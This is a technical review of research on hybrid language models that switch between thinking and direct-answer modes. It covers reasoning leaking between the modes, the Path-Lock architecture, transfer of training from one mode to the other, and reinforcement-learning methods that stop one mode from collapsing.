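A comparison with an older model cannot show what caused the leak in Qwen3-8B, so the Case Western group trained three models on 80,000 mathematics examples each. The thinking replies came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the direct replies from NuminaMath, a collection of written solutions. The hybrid model trained on both, with about five thinking replies for every four direct ones. All three models started from the same weights, which the paper describes as the base version of Qwen2.5-7B in its text but as the instruction-tuned version in a caption. The table shows their MATH500 results.

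| Training replies | Mode tested | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Reflective words in all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | Thinking | 86.66 | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Both | Thinking | 86.12 | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Both | Non-thinking | 77.42 | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Direct only | Non-thinking | 53.10 | 430 | 0 |

Learning to answer directly did almost no harm to the hybrid's thinking mode, even though the hybrid was trained on only about 44,000 thinking replies, compared with 80,000 for the thinking-only model. Its non-thinking mode, however, was 24 points more accurate than the direct-only model and used seven times as many tokens.

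These results don't fit the two-policy reading, because non-thinking mode did no worse in the hybrid than in a model of its own, and thinking mode did only half a point worse. The hybrid did keep reasoning at length when told not to, which is the failure of control that the switch reading predicts.

The hybrid's averages are close to what a faulty switch would produce. Suppose the switch failed on 62 percent of questions, so the hybrid wrote full thinking-style replies to those and answered the rest like the direct-only model. Its answers would average about 2,970 tokens and 13.1 reflective words, and it would score about 73.5 percent. The actual figures are 2,971 tokens, 12.9 reflective words and 77.4 percent. An in-between style on every question could give similar averages, so only the spread of answer lengths would show which happened.

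AIME'24 is harder to use because the paper's figures for the hybrid without thinking seem to conflict. The main comparison gives 5 percent in 854 tokens, but the same figures also appear for a different model, trained on 140,000 examples. Another table, whose other figures match this hybrid, gives 23.3 percent in 5,744 tokens. If the second result is right, a faulty switch explains it less well, since the same calculation predicts only about 14 percent.

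The comparison also exaggerates the effect of combining the modes. The hybrid was trained on fewer than half as many direct replies as the direct-only model, about 36,000 against 80,000. The direct-only model was also weak. Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores about 75 percent on MATH500 without any of this training, so imitating NuminaMath's terse solutions may have made direct answers worse. Another hybrid, trained on the same mixture of 80,000 examples, still leaked, but much less, scoring 63.2 percent in 1,086 tokens.

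### Four ways to reduce the leak

The group then varied the training data and found four factors that affect the length of non-thinking answers. The table gives one result for each factor, all for models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested on MATH500 in non-thinking mode.

| Change in training | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples → 140,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1 → 63.9 |
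| Both modes answer the same questions → different questions (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1 → 61.8 |
| About one direct reply per thinking reply → two (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2 → 66.8 |
| One mixed pass → thinking replies first, then the mixture (20,000 examples) | 2,214 → 870 | 60.1 → 47.3 |

More training data did not always make non-thinking answers shorter. When the group trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, its non-thinking answers on GPQA-Diamond shrank to 987 tokens with 80,000 examples but grew to 3,353 with 140,000. Increasing the share of direct replies leaves fewer thinking replies in a dataset of fixed size, which can lower thinking-mode accuracy. On AIME'24, that accuracy fell from 27.7 percent with roughly equal shares to 20.6 percent with four direct replies for each thinking reply.

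SK Telecom credited A.X K2's reliable switching to training both modes on the same questions, but in this experiment the leak between modes was smaller when each mode had different questions. The difference almost vanished on Llama. With the number of examples fixed, using different questions also doubles the number of distinct questions, which may be the real cause of the smaller leak.

Training on thinking replies first, the order Qwen used for Qwen3, shortened the answers but lowered their accuracy by 13 points with 20,000 examples and by 19 points with 40,000. The drop disappeared only at 140,000 examples.

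The group's final recipe therefore uses this order with 140,000 examples. It keeps the same questions for both modes because different ones would have left a smaller dataset. Compared with a single mixed pass on 80,000 examples, the recipe cut the average non-thinking answer on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and the number of reflective words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63 percent. A single mixed pass on 140,000 examples brought the average down to 776 tokens, so more than half the reduction in length came from the extra data.

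The recipe did not preserve non-thinking accuracy on every test, although the group concludes that it maintains accuracy in both modes. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, non-thinking accuracy fell from 81.0 to 60.6 percent as the answers shrank from 2,014 tokens to 957, apparently because they contained less leaked reasoning.

The group's proposed explanation for why the order matters is the Interference Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, thinking replies affect the weights so strongly that a model learning both modes at once has trouble learning to be brief. If it learns to reason first, later training only has to teach it when to reason. The group calls this a plausible interpretation and has not tested it directly. The hypothesis is closer to the switch reading than its name suggests, because the proposed interference harms the model's control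 over when to reason, not the reasoning itself.

Other researchers also report conflict during training. *ADaPT* (2026) argues that rewards based on the length of a whole reply make conflict unavoidable when a model learns long and short reasoning together. In *Think in Blocks* (2025), a model's accuracy fell by 23.9 points after fine-tuning on a mix of direct and long replies, and reinforcement learning later reversed the drop. This drop could mean that the model reasoned worse, or only that it reasoned on fewer questions.

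### Path-Lock Expert

Wang and colleagues designed Path-Lock Expert to stop the modes from pushing on the same weights. A model like Qwen3 is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes the activations at each token separately. Path-Lock makes a second copy of the feed-forward block in every layer, so that each mode has its own. The modes share everything else, including attention and the final step that turns activations into token probabilities. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

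$$a = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x' = a + F_m(a)$$

where x is what enters the layer, x′ is what leaves it, and F<sub>m</sub> is the feed-forward block for mode m.

The software chooses the block based on the last /think or /no_think in the prompt. It chooses once, before the answer begins, and uses that mode's blocks in every layer until the answer ends. Path-Lock therefore has no router to train, unlike the many large models that learn one to pick among several feed-forward "experts" for each token. Each training example adjusts the shared weights and the blocks for its own mode, but not the other mode's blocks. The network stores about 1.67 times as many weights as the original but does no more computation per token, because only one mode's block runs in each layer.

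Wang and colleagues also work out when shared weights would cause harm. Let g<sub>n</sub> and g<sub>t</sub> be the gradients for non-thinking and thinking examples, meaning the directions in which each mode's error grows fastest. Let π<sub>n</sub> and π<sub>t</sub> be the shares of the two kinds of example, and η the size of a training step. If both modes share a block, one step changes the non-thinking error by approximately

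$$\Delta L_n \approx -\eta\left(\pi_n \lVert g_n \rVert^2 + \pi_t\, g_n \cdot g_t\right)$$

For example, with a single weight and equal shares, the thinking examples might push the weight in the opposite direction from the non-thinking examples and three times as hard, so that g<sub>n</sub> = 1 and g<sub>t</sub> = −3. The bracket is then 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the non-thinking error rises by η. With separate blocks, the second term disappears and the error falls by 0.5η. The formula shows what interference would require, but not whether the gradients in a real hybrid conflict this strongly.

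For the main test, the group started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a later release without a thinking mode. They trained two versions on the same 27,000 thinking replies and 27,000 direct ones: a Path-Lock network and a standard hybrid that used the order from their earlier recipe. Qwen3-235B wrote the direct replies in non-thinking mode, and the group kept only correct replies that were within a length limit and contained no reflective words. The table compares the two models in non-thinking mode.

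| Test | Model | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Reflective words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | Standard hybrid | 35.33 | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| AIME'24 | Path-Lock | 44.67 | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Standard hybrid | 45.96 | 2,514 | 5.34 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Path-Lock | 45.86 | 736 | 0.23 |
| MATH500 | Standard hybrid | 83.28 | 1,040 | 0.15 |
| MATH500 | Path-Lock | 82.36 | 702 | 0.05 |
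| MMLU-STEM | Standard hybrid | 86.71 | 264 | 0.06 |
| MMLU-STEM | Path-Lock | 86.61 | 180 | 0.02 |

On AIME'24, Path-Lock's non-thinking answers were more accurate than the standard hybrid's and less than half as long, while its thinking mode did about as well (61.33 against 60.00 percent). The non-thinking gain is the group's best evidence that sharing weights can reduce accuracy and not just control, but it amounts to about three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, accuracy stayed within a point and the answers got shorter. With Llama-3.1-8B, separate blocks improved non-thinking accuracy on all four tests, for instance from 47.2 to 56.0 percent on MATH500.

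Some of the published figures may be unreliable. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B look much larger, up to 33 points on MMLU-STEM, but its scores seem to come from versions trained on two different datasets. In a table about the released Qwen3-4B, the thinking-mode figures for MATH500 match those for Qwen3-8B in the earlier paper. Two other tables give different figures for Qwen3-4B on AIME'24 in non-thinking mode. One lists 12,506 tokens and 0.17 reflective words per answer, and the other lists 4,636 tokens and 2.54 reflective words.

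The extra weights could also explain part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues show that a Path-Lock network gives exactly the same output as the original model before training, so adding the second set of blocks has no effect by itself. But training can then adjust more weights than in the standard hybrid. A control with as many extra weights, shared between the modes, would show how much the separation contributes.

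The group compared Path-Lock with single-mode models, starting all of them from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no training after pretraining. On MATH500, Path-Lock's non-thinking mode scored 64.5 percent in 368 tokens, and a model trained only on direct replies scored 64.3 percent in 358. In thinking mode, Path-Lock scored 82.4 percent, against 80.5 for a thinking-only model. Being in the same network as a thinking mode therefore barely changed the non-thinking mode's accuracy. In the group's earlier experiment, sharing all the weights between modes had raised non-thinking accuracy 24 points above that of the direct-only model. Separate blocks seem to prevent both the leak of reasoning into non-thinking replies and the gain in accuracy, but this comparison included no standard hybrid to confirm it.

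Path-Lock's success shows that both modes can work with the same attention, so a well-separated hybrid does not need two complete networks. Wang and colleagues interpret their design as separating how the model answers ("expression policy") more than what it can do ("core competence"), which fits the idea of a common store of abilities. However, the sharing is limited, because each mode has its own feed-forward blocks, and these hold about two-thirds of the original model's weights.

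In standard Qwen3 models, Zhu and colleagues traced most of the signal that keeps the model in non-thinking mode to a small set of units in the attention layers, which Path-Lock shares between the modes. Path-Lock's result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary hybrid switches modes in its feed-forward blocks. Some reflective words still appear in Path-Lock's non-thinking answers, and their number varies with the starting model. On AIME'24, these answers averaged 0.02 reflective words when Path-Lock started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.35 from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.39 from the hybrid Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shared attention layers keep reasoning habits from the starting model.

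### Why leakage need not mean interference

Both papers open with the same example of leakage. Qwen3-8B, solving an AIME problem in non-thinking mode, writes "Wait — this is not correct" in its visible answer. But the prompt begins by asking the model to "reason step by step", so the user asked for visible working, and noticing a mistake in that working is little evidence that two policies are in conflict.

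Lei and colleagues found that models write out reasoning even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so the prompt isn't the whole explanation. They tested six models, including three sizes of Qwen3, with thinking off or at its lowest setting, and told them only where to put the final answer. On open-ended mathematics problems, 99.7 percent of the answers contained at least one step of inference. When the researchers asked for the answer "directly without any reasoning", 62 percent still contained one. In the models that could turn thinking off completely, this stricter instruction also lowered accuracy by about 15 points, so the written steps had been helping.

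Another weakness is the comparison model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It belongs to an older generation, so its shorter and less accurate answers may reflect older training rather than the absence of a second mode. The group acknowledges that Qwen had not released a comparable Qwen3 model without a thinking mode at the time of the study. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is now a better comparison, and it also reasons at length. On AIME'24 it averaged 9,932 tokens and 2.06 reflective words per answer and scored 63.33 percent. Adding /no_think to the prompt reduced the average length only to 7,950 tokens and the score to 56.67 percent.

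Qwen3-4B-Instruct has only one mode but still uses many reflective words, which is evidence against the idea that these words are a symptom of two modes interfering. Wang and colleagues reply that the model comes from a hybrid family and may have inherited the habit. If so, the habit can persist without a second mode. It also seems to help, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored higher on AIME'24 than either mode of the Path-Lock model trained from it.

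Leakage could therefore be useful transfer, in which the non-thinking mode borrows a skill from the thinking mode. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) attribute 42 to 79 percent of the gains from further training in non-thinking mode to a drift towards thinking mode. Longer answers are not always better, though. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 69.0 percent using 17 tokens per answer. After the group's final recipe, its non-thinking mode scored 56.5 percent using 736. Training only on mathematics may have caused some of that loss. On AIME'24, the standard hybrid used twice as many tokens as Path-Lock and got fewer problems right, so at least some of its leaked reasoning did not help.

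Lei and colleagues also found that the amount of visible reasoning depends on the form of the question. They gave Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, both in their original form and rewritten in two other forms. In multiple-choice form, 10.5 percent of the replies contained only the answer. When the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, the figure rose to 62.5 percent, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 78 percent. When the model had to produce the number itself, every reply contained something besides the answer, and accuracy fell to 52.6 percent. The weights and the mode were the same each time, so a fixed amount of interference cannot explain the difference. A model that writes out more working when the answer is harder to produce would behave this way even without a thinking mode.

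## What further training of one mode does to the other

The experiments on separating the modes trained both together, so each result mixed the effects of both kinds of training on the same weights. A simpler test is to train a finished hybrid in one mode only and see how the other changes. In 2026 researchers ran several such tests, mostly on Qwen3 and almost entirely on competition mathematics. In related work, developers use one reward for both modes and let the model choose between them, which can make one mode disappear.

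### How to read a transfer result

An improvement in the untrained mode favours the one-policy reading, and a decline favours the two-policy reading. No change is harder to interpret. If only non-thinking mode was trained, the model may have learned a skill that works only in that mode, which fits the two-policy reading. Or it may have started doing in its visible answer what it already did in the thinking block, which fits the switch reading. Thinking mode wouldn't improve in that case because it already had the skill. The new replies should also come to resemble thinking, which can help distinguish the two cases. Partial transfer is compatible with all three readings, since thinking mode usually starts far ahead and has less room to improve.

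### Training in one mode and testing in both

Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and tested each version in both modes. Their reinforcement learning used GRPO, a common method in which the model writes several replies to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. In their self-distillation runs, a student with thinking off learned to match a teacher that was a copy of itself. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of contest problems (AIME'24, AIME'25 and HMMT'25). The distillation rows cover runs in which the teacher saw no reference solution.

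| Further training | Thinking mode (%) | Non-thinking mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, thinking on | 63.7 | 20.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, thinking off | 64.3 | 23.7 |
| Distillation from a non-thinking teacher | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Distillation from a thinking teacher | 65.3 | 44.6 |

Each mode scored slightly higher after reinforcement learning in the other, and thinking mode gained more from non-thinking training than from its own, but these differences are too small to rely on. For each test mode, the researchers reported the saved version of the model with the best average on these same problems, which inflates small gains. The two scores in a row can also come from different points in training, so thinking mode could have become worse later in training without the table showing it.

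Still, there is no sign of serious interference. Distillation from a thinking teacher more than doubled the non-thinking score, and the best thinking score was no lower than before. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems raised the non-thinking score even more, to 50.0, and left the thinking score at 63.0. *A.X K1 Technical Report* warns that training a merged model only on ordinary instructions may weaken its reasoning. That could still be true, because ordinary instructions cover far more than mathematics.

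Adhinarta and colleagues also measured the direction in which each kind of training pushes the weights. They calculated the cosine similarity between each direction and that of non-thinking reinforcement learning on problems outside the training set. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. It was +0.118 for non-thinking reinforcement learning on the training problems and −0.014 (margin of error 0.019) for thinking-mode reinforcement learning.

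The similarity measure in the interference formula from the Path-Lock work is a poor guide to the outcome of training. When the similarity is zero, the formula's term for the other mode vanishes, so training one mode should neither help nor harm the other. A negative similarity should mean harm, but distillation from a thinking teacher scored about −0.16 and produced the 25-point gain in the table.

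### Where the non-thinking gains come from

Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 using GRPO with thinking off, and rewarded only a correct final answer. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's non-thinking accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent. Its replies grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and reflective words per reply rose from 1.3 to 13. The new replies scored higher than the original non-thinking ones 94 percent of the time on the researchers' measure of resemblance to thinking.

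Wang and colleagues describe a hybrid's non-thinking mode as "a softened form of thinking", and this training made it steadily more like full thinking. It still fell well short of the original models' thinking mode, in which they wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem with 120 or more reflective words, and Qwen3-8B scored 74 percent.

The resemblance doesn't prove that the gain came from thinking mode, since a model could learn a new way of solving hard problems that also happens to be long. To test this, Zhu and colleagues exaggerated the change that training had made to each weight. For example, if training had moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.51, tripling the change would put it at 0.53. They then ran the resulting model with thinking off.

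The exaggerated models began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, even though the template had already closed the block and the reward did not depend on the marker. With the change tripled, the marker appeared in 51 percent of replies, compared with none of 1,260 replies from the original model. It typically came 91 percent of the way through a reply, compared with 92 percent in real thinking mode. Accuracy reached at most 72 percent, below the original thinking mode's 74 percent.

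The switch reading predicts a ceiling at thinking mode's level. However, the test is exploratory, because the exaggerated models are far from anything that training produced and the researchers tried out the multipliers on the same 90 problems. Their other main test also supports the switch reading. They took the small part of the trained model's activations that best separates the two modes and reset it to its original values, which removed 75 percent of the gain. Resetting an equally large part chosen without reference to the modes removed 22 percent.

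Liu and Honavar used a similar method to reach their estimate of 42 to 79 percent, testing three hybrids and three training methods. They took the average difference in activations between the modes and subtracted as much of it as training had added. They also added the difference to the models before this training, which recovered 92 to 110 percent of the best trained version's gain.

Their most useful result for transfer is that training non-thinking mode moved its activations most of the way towards those of thinking mode, which stayed roughly where they were. In Qwen3-8B, GRPO with thinking off moved the average non-thinking activations by 53 percent of the original gap between the modes after 200 steps, and by 66 percent after 500. The thinking activations moved by only 6 and 10 percent. This also explains why thinking scores hardly change in the table above, since the skill came from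 thinking mode, which had little to gain from the training.

Part of the gain remained when Liu and Honavar removed the drift. Some of the remaining gain may be new skill in non-thinking mode itself, but they caution that a single average difference can miss other forms of leakage.

Rewarding correct answers can revive a thinking mode that the developer has turned off, and Zhu and colleagues found a plausible cause. Among the original model's replies to the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking slightly more than the wrong ones, by about 3 percentile points. GRPO makes the correct replies more probable, and a single training step measurably shifted the activations towards thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the replies to each question, the shift reversed slightly. Checking one's work gets more answers right, so training for correctness selects for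 it. This can explain the drift without assuming that two policies compete.

### Copying a thinking teacher

The largest gain in the earlier table came from a teacher with thinking on. Students of such teachers carried the format of thinking mode into their non-thinking replies. In up to 70 percent of these replies, they reasoned in the first person, reached an answer, wrote the marker that closes a thinking block, and then set out a clean solution. Adhinarta and colleagues found no such markers after reinforcement learning, and found them in at most 6.7 percent of replies after distillation from a non-thinking teacher. The students of thinking teachers also wrote replies 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before.

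The researchers also tried giving the teacher the solution to a different problem. On the three larger Qwen3 models, this changed non-thinking accuracy by 0.2 points at most, while turning on the teacher's thinking raised it by 17 to 29 points. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports the same pattern across three sizes of Qwen3 and calls it "reasoning arbitrage". Teachers that saw only the problem often did at least as well as those that saw the solution.

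In both studies, a skill carries over from thinking mode to non-thinking mode, but the model also starts to write out its thinking in non-thinking mode. This weakens the evidence that the two modes share one policy. If the model has to write a thinking block to use the skill, the skill may still depend on being in something close to thinking mode.

### Transfer without longer answers

A gain in accuracy is better evidence of a shared skill when the answers also get shorter, because leaked reasoning would normally make them longer. *TACLer* (Lai and Nissim, 2026) reports such a gain for DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion weights that its developers made by giving a small reasoning model a long course of reinforcement learning in thinking mode. With thinking skipped, DeepScaleR was more accurate than the original model at every difficulty level of MATH500, and its replies were shorter. The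 simplest explanation is that practice in thinking mode improved something that direct answers also use, such as algebra or the choice of method.

In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the non-thinking score rose by only 1.6 points after thinking-mode training. DeepScaleR's larger gain may reflect its much longer training or its weaker start. Its starting model had also never learned a separate non-thinking mode, so its two ways of answering were less distinct to begin with. Lai and Nissim got direct answers from it by filling the thinking block with a sentence about solving the problem directly.

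*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports that, with the same teachers, students that trained on their own direct replies improved in thinking mode, while students that trained on their own thinking replies got worse in it. This held for Qwen3-1.7B and, with one of the teachers, for SmolLM3-3B. Training covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each reply, which may be most of a direct reply but is only the opening of a long chain of thought. The damage could therefore come from correcting the start of the reasoning and ignoring the rest.

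All of these experiments measured skills that thinking mode already had, mostly in mathematics. A clearer test would train one mode on something neither mode showed beforehand, such as an invented fact, an unusual tone or a habit of giving harmful advice. If it then appeared in the other mode, that mode could not have been its source.

### TACLer's case for training both modes together

Lai and Nissim argue that the two modes help each other when both are trained with reinforcement learning. They suggest that a model trained only on direct answers writes longer ones to make up for the missing thinking, while a model trained in both modes can compress what it learns from thinking into short replies. They tested this on the same small reasoning model that DeepScaleR was built from. The table shows their results averaged over MATH500, AMC (another American school contest), AIME'24 and AIME'25,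 with token counts rounded.

| Training | Mode tested | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Thinking | 47.8 | 9,500 |
| None | Non-thinking | 36.1 | 3,000 |
| Non-thinking only, 280 steps | Non-thinking | 51.5 | 6,000 |
| Both modes, 280 steps | Non-thinking | 48.1 | 4,100 |
| Both modes, 280 steps | Thinking | 52.1 | 6,800 |
| Both modes, full training | Non-thinking | 57.1 | 4,700 |
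| Both modes, full training | Thinking | 59.0 | 5,400 |

After 280 steps, direct answers were shorter with joint training than with non-thinking training alone, but also 3.4 points less accurate. This result supports the claim about compression, but not a general claim that each mode improves the other. The joint run may have had fewer direct answers to learn from, which would put it at a disadvantage. Lai and Nissim also did not train a thinking-only version for comparison, so the direct answers may have contributed nothing to the thinking mode's good score.

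By the end of full training, the two modes had nearly merged. Direct answers had grown longer, thinking had become much shorter, and turning thinking off reduced token use by only about 14 percent and accuracy by two points. Using one reward for both modes seems to have removed most of the difference between them, which fits the view that they are a single policy. But a length limit also caused part of the convergence. Training capped every reply at about 8,000 tokens, while the original model's thinking on AIME problems averaged more than 12,000.

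### Letting the model choose

TACLer leaves the choice of mode to the user. A developer can instead train the model to choose, usually with the first token of its reply. The policy then splits into two factors:

$$p(m, a \mid q) = p(m \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, m)$$

The first factor is the choice of mode m for question q, and the second is everything the model writes afterwards. Reinforcement learning can improve both at once. If replies with thinking score above average on a question, training makes every token in them more probable, including the token that started them.

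*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical account of why such training could produce thinking. Thinking doesn't change the outside world, so it earns no reward directly. It can increase reward only by changing the model's own state in a way that leads to better actions later. This requires the model to contain abilities that thinking can trigger, an idea close to the switch reading.

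Rewarding only correct answers would usually favour thinking, so developers add a penalty for length or a bonus for answering directly. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time with thinking and 70 percent without. It gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses λ points whenever it thinks. It then averages 0.9 − λ points with thinking and 0.7 without, so thinking scores higher only when λ is below 0.2. If thinking adds 4,000 tokens, that threshold equals a penalty of 0.05 points per thousand tokens.

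### How one mode disappears

Now suppose the model hasn't yet learned to tell questions apart and thinks with the same probability p on all of them. Its average reward is

$$J(p) = p\,(0.9 - \lambda) + (1 - p)\,0.7 = 0.7 + p\,(0.2 - \lambda)$$

This is a straight line, so unless λ is exactly 0.2, the best value of p is either 1 or 0. A penalty of 0.1 pushes the model towards always thinking, and a penalty of 0.3 towards never thinking.

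Using one mode for everything can be a poor policy even when it has the better average. Suppose the same 90 and 70 percent come from two equally common kinds of question, and the penalty is 0.1:

| Questions | Correct with thinking | Correct without | Reward with thinking | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 98% | 96% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Hard half | 82% | 44% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| All | 90% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.70 |

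Thinking only on the hard half would earn 0.84, more than always thinking or always answering directly. To discover this, the model has to keep trying direct answers on easy questions. But thinking does better on average, so training can push the model towards always thinking before it has learned which questions are easy.

Once p is close to 1, training can lower it only slowly. With the usual way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities, the gradient on the choice is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. If GRPO draws eight replies to a question from a model that thinks 99 percent of the time, all eight will use thinking in 92 percent of cases, leaving no direct answer to compare them with. A single policy choosing between any two actions can collapse in the same way, so mode collapse doesn't require two conflicting policies.

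Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, found a second cause in how GRPO weights tokens. The version they started from averages the training signal over all the tokens in a reply, so the one token that sets the mode has a weight of 1/(T + 1), where T is the number of tokens after it. That weight is about 1/500 in a direct answer of 500 tokens and about 1/8,000 in a thinking reply of 8,000 tokens, so the model learns from success to choose direct answers 16 times as fast as it learns to choose thinking. In their experiment, fewer than ten of the roughly one thousand replies in each step used thinking within 120 training steps, and the model had stopped distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

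### Three attempts to keep both modes

Fang and colleagues fixed the arithmetic by giving the choice token a weight of its own. For each reply, their method trains on

$$\alpha\, L_0 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t$$

where L<sub>0</sub> is the training signal for the choice token and L<sub>t</sub> is the signal for each later token. They set α to 1/1,000. That is about the weight the choice token would have had in a 1,000-token reply under the old rule, so the method doesn't make the choice more important overall. It makes the weight equal for long and short replies.

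With a much larger α of 0.5, the model settled sooner on when to think and when to answer directly, but it did so too early. It stopped giving direct answers to questions that it would have learned to answer directly with more practice. With the smaller value, the model first thought more often, because thinking was more accurate, and then returned to answering directly more often as its direct answers improved.

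Thinkless gives a reward of 1 for a correct direct answer, 1 − γ for a correct answer after thinking, and −1 for any wrong answer. If thinking is 90 percent accurate and direct answering 70 percent, their expected rewards are 0.8 − 0.9γ and 0.4, so direct answering is favored once γ exceeds about 0.44. This threshold would be lower without the penalty for wrong answers.

*AdaptThink* describes a different remedy. Its developers set out to make the model skip thinking as often as possible without letting accuracy fall below the original model's. In practice, each reply's score for training is

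$$A = \delta \cdot [\text{thinking skipped}] + R - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$$

The bracket is 1 if the model skipped thinking and 0 otherwise, R is 1 for a correct answer, and the last term is the original model's average accuracy on that question. The model becomes more likely to skip thinking only where the accuracy of its direct answers is within δ of both the current thinking mode's accuracy and the original model's. With δ = 0.05, the model in the example above should skip thinking on the easy questions, where the gap is 2 points, and think on the hard ones, where the gap is 38 points.

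This rule can't work if the model never tries one of the modes. The developers started with a reasoning model that almost always thought, and ordinary GRPO didn't change that. They therefore forced half of the training replies to skip thinking and the other half to begin with it, and corrected for this when updating the weights. This ensures that training always includes examples of both modes, however strongly the model comes to prefer one.

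Both teams trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same starting model as TACLer's. The table shows their results, including on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their starting scores differ because they tested under different conditions, so each method is better compared with its own starting point than with the other method.

| Test | Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Replies that used thinking (%) |
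|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Thinkless | 83.5 → 84.2 | 1,919 → 624 | 13 |
| GSM8K | AdaptThink | 79.0 → 83.1 | 978 → 480 | 13 |
| MATH500 | Thinkless | 86.1 → 81.8 | 5,675 → 2,555 | 52 |
| MATH500 | AdaptThink | 80.6 → 82.0 | 4,887 → 1,782 | 23 |
| AIME'24 | Thinkless | 28.0 → 27.3 | 18,063 → 7,099 | 100 |
| AIME'24 | AdaptThink | 29.4 → 31.0 | 12,073 → 6,679 | 60 |

Both models kept two modes and used thinking more often on harder tests. But the choice of mode doesn't explain all of the reduction in tokens. On AIME'24, Thinkless used thinking every time and still produced 61 percent fewer tokens, so its thinking must have become shorter. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the reward for short correct answers, which was meant to guide the choice between modes.

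Something similar may have happened in the other direction with AdaptThink. With δ raised to 0.1, the small model skipped thinking in 83.5 percent of its AIME'24 replies, and all its replies together averaged 5,301 tokens. Even if every thinking reply had reached the 16,000-token limit, the direct ones must have averaged at least 3,100 tokens, compared with 2,190 for the original model with thinking skipped. Some of the reasoning seems to have moved into the visible answer. At δ = 0.05, AdaptThink reports little change in how many direct replies contained words like "Wait". The share rose from 0.9 to 4.2 percent in a larger model and did not rise in the small one.

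Lingjie Jiang and colleagues' *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) also uses a reinforcement learning method, called HGPO, to control the choice of mode.

### Learned choice against simpler methods

Training a model to choose its mode is worthwhile only if it works better than methods that take less effort. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods on six models and five tests of mathematics, science and programming. The first prompts the model to match its effort to the question. The second uses a router that estimates the question's difficulty and picks a mode before the answer begins. The third starts in non-thinking mode and switches midway if the text shows signs of uncertainty. The table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B without extra training.

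| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 40.9 | 16,400 |
| Never thinking | 42.4 | 5,500 |
| Prompt | 47.6 | 12,400 |
| Router | 44.1 | 14,300 |
| Switching midway | 45.8 | 21,200 |

The first two rows are a real case of the problem in the worked example. Non-thinking mode has the higher average and costs a third as much to run, so a policy that chose the mode with the higher average would never use thinking mode. But thinking mode did better on the 2025 AIME, scoring 70.0 percent against 53.3. Its average was lower because it trailed by 9 to 14 points on the programming tests.

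Ning and colleagues conclude that prompting consistently gives the best balance of accuracy and token use, but their results for other models are mixed. With gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, prompting saved many tokens but scored 3.5 and 5.2 points lower than always thinking. With Qwen3.5-2B, prompting used more tokens than always thinking, and never thinking was the most accurate. Switching midway did best on DeepSeek-V3.1, with 75.8 percent to prompting's 74.7, while prompting did best on the largest model, Kimi-K2.5.

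They also trained each method by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. Accuracy stayed similar throughout. The clearest benefit was that reinforcement learning cut routers' token use more than other training did. On this evidence, training a system to choose the mode mainly reduces token use. A hybrid that follows a well-written prompt can already make much of this choice itself, as some later products do.

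### Losing a mode is different from being torn between two

Mode collapse develops across thousands of training replies, each in a single mode, rather than through a struggle between two drives. Thinkless and AdaptThink protect against it during training, by continuing to supply examples of both modes or by weighting them fairly, but this protection plays no part in the finished model's answers.

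A conflict at the moment of answering would be different, because both modes would have to influence the same reply, each favouring its own continuation. On MATH500, the probability that Thinkless's model opens with thinking varies smoothly from almost 0 on simple calculations to almost 1 on questions with several conditions. This graded preference isn't such a conflict, because even at 0.5 the model draws one token and answers in the mode that token selects. Switching midway isn't one either, because in the untrained version in HRBench, outside software monitors for uncertainty and then starts the other mode.

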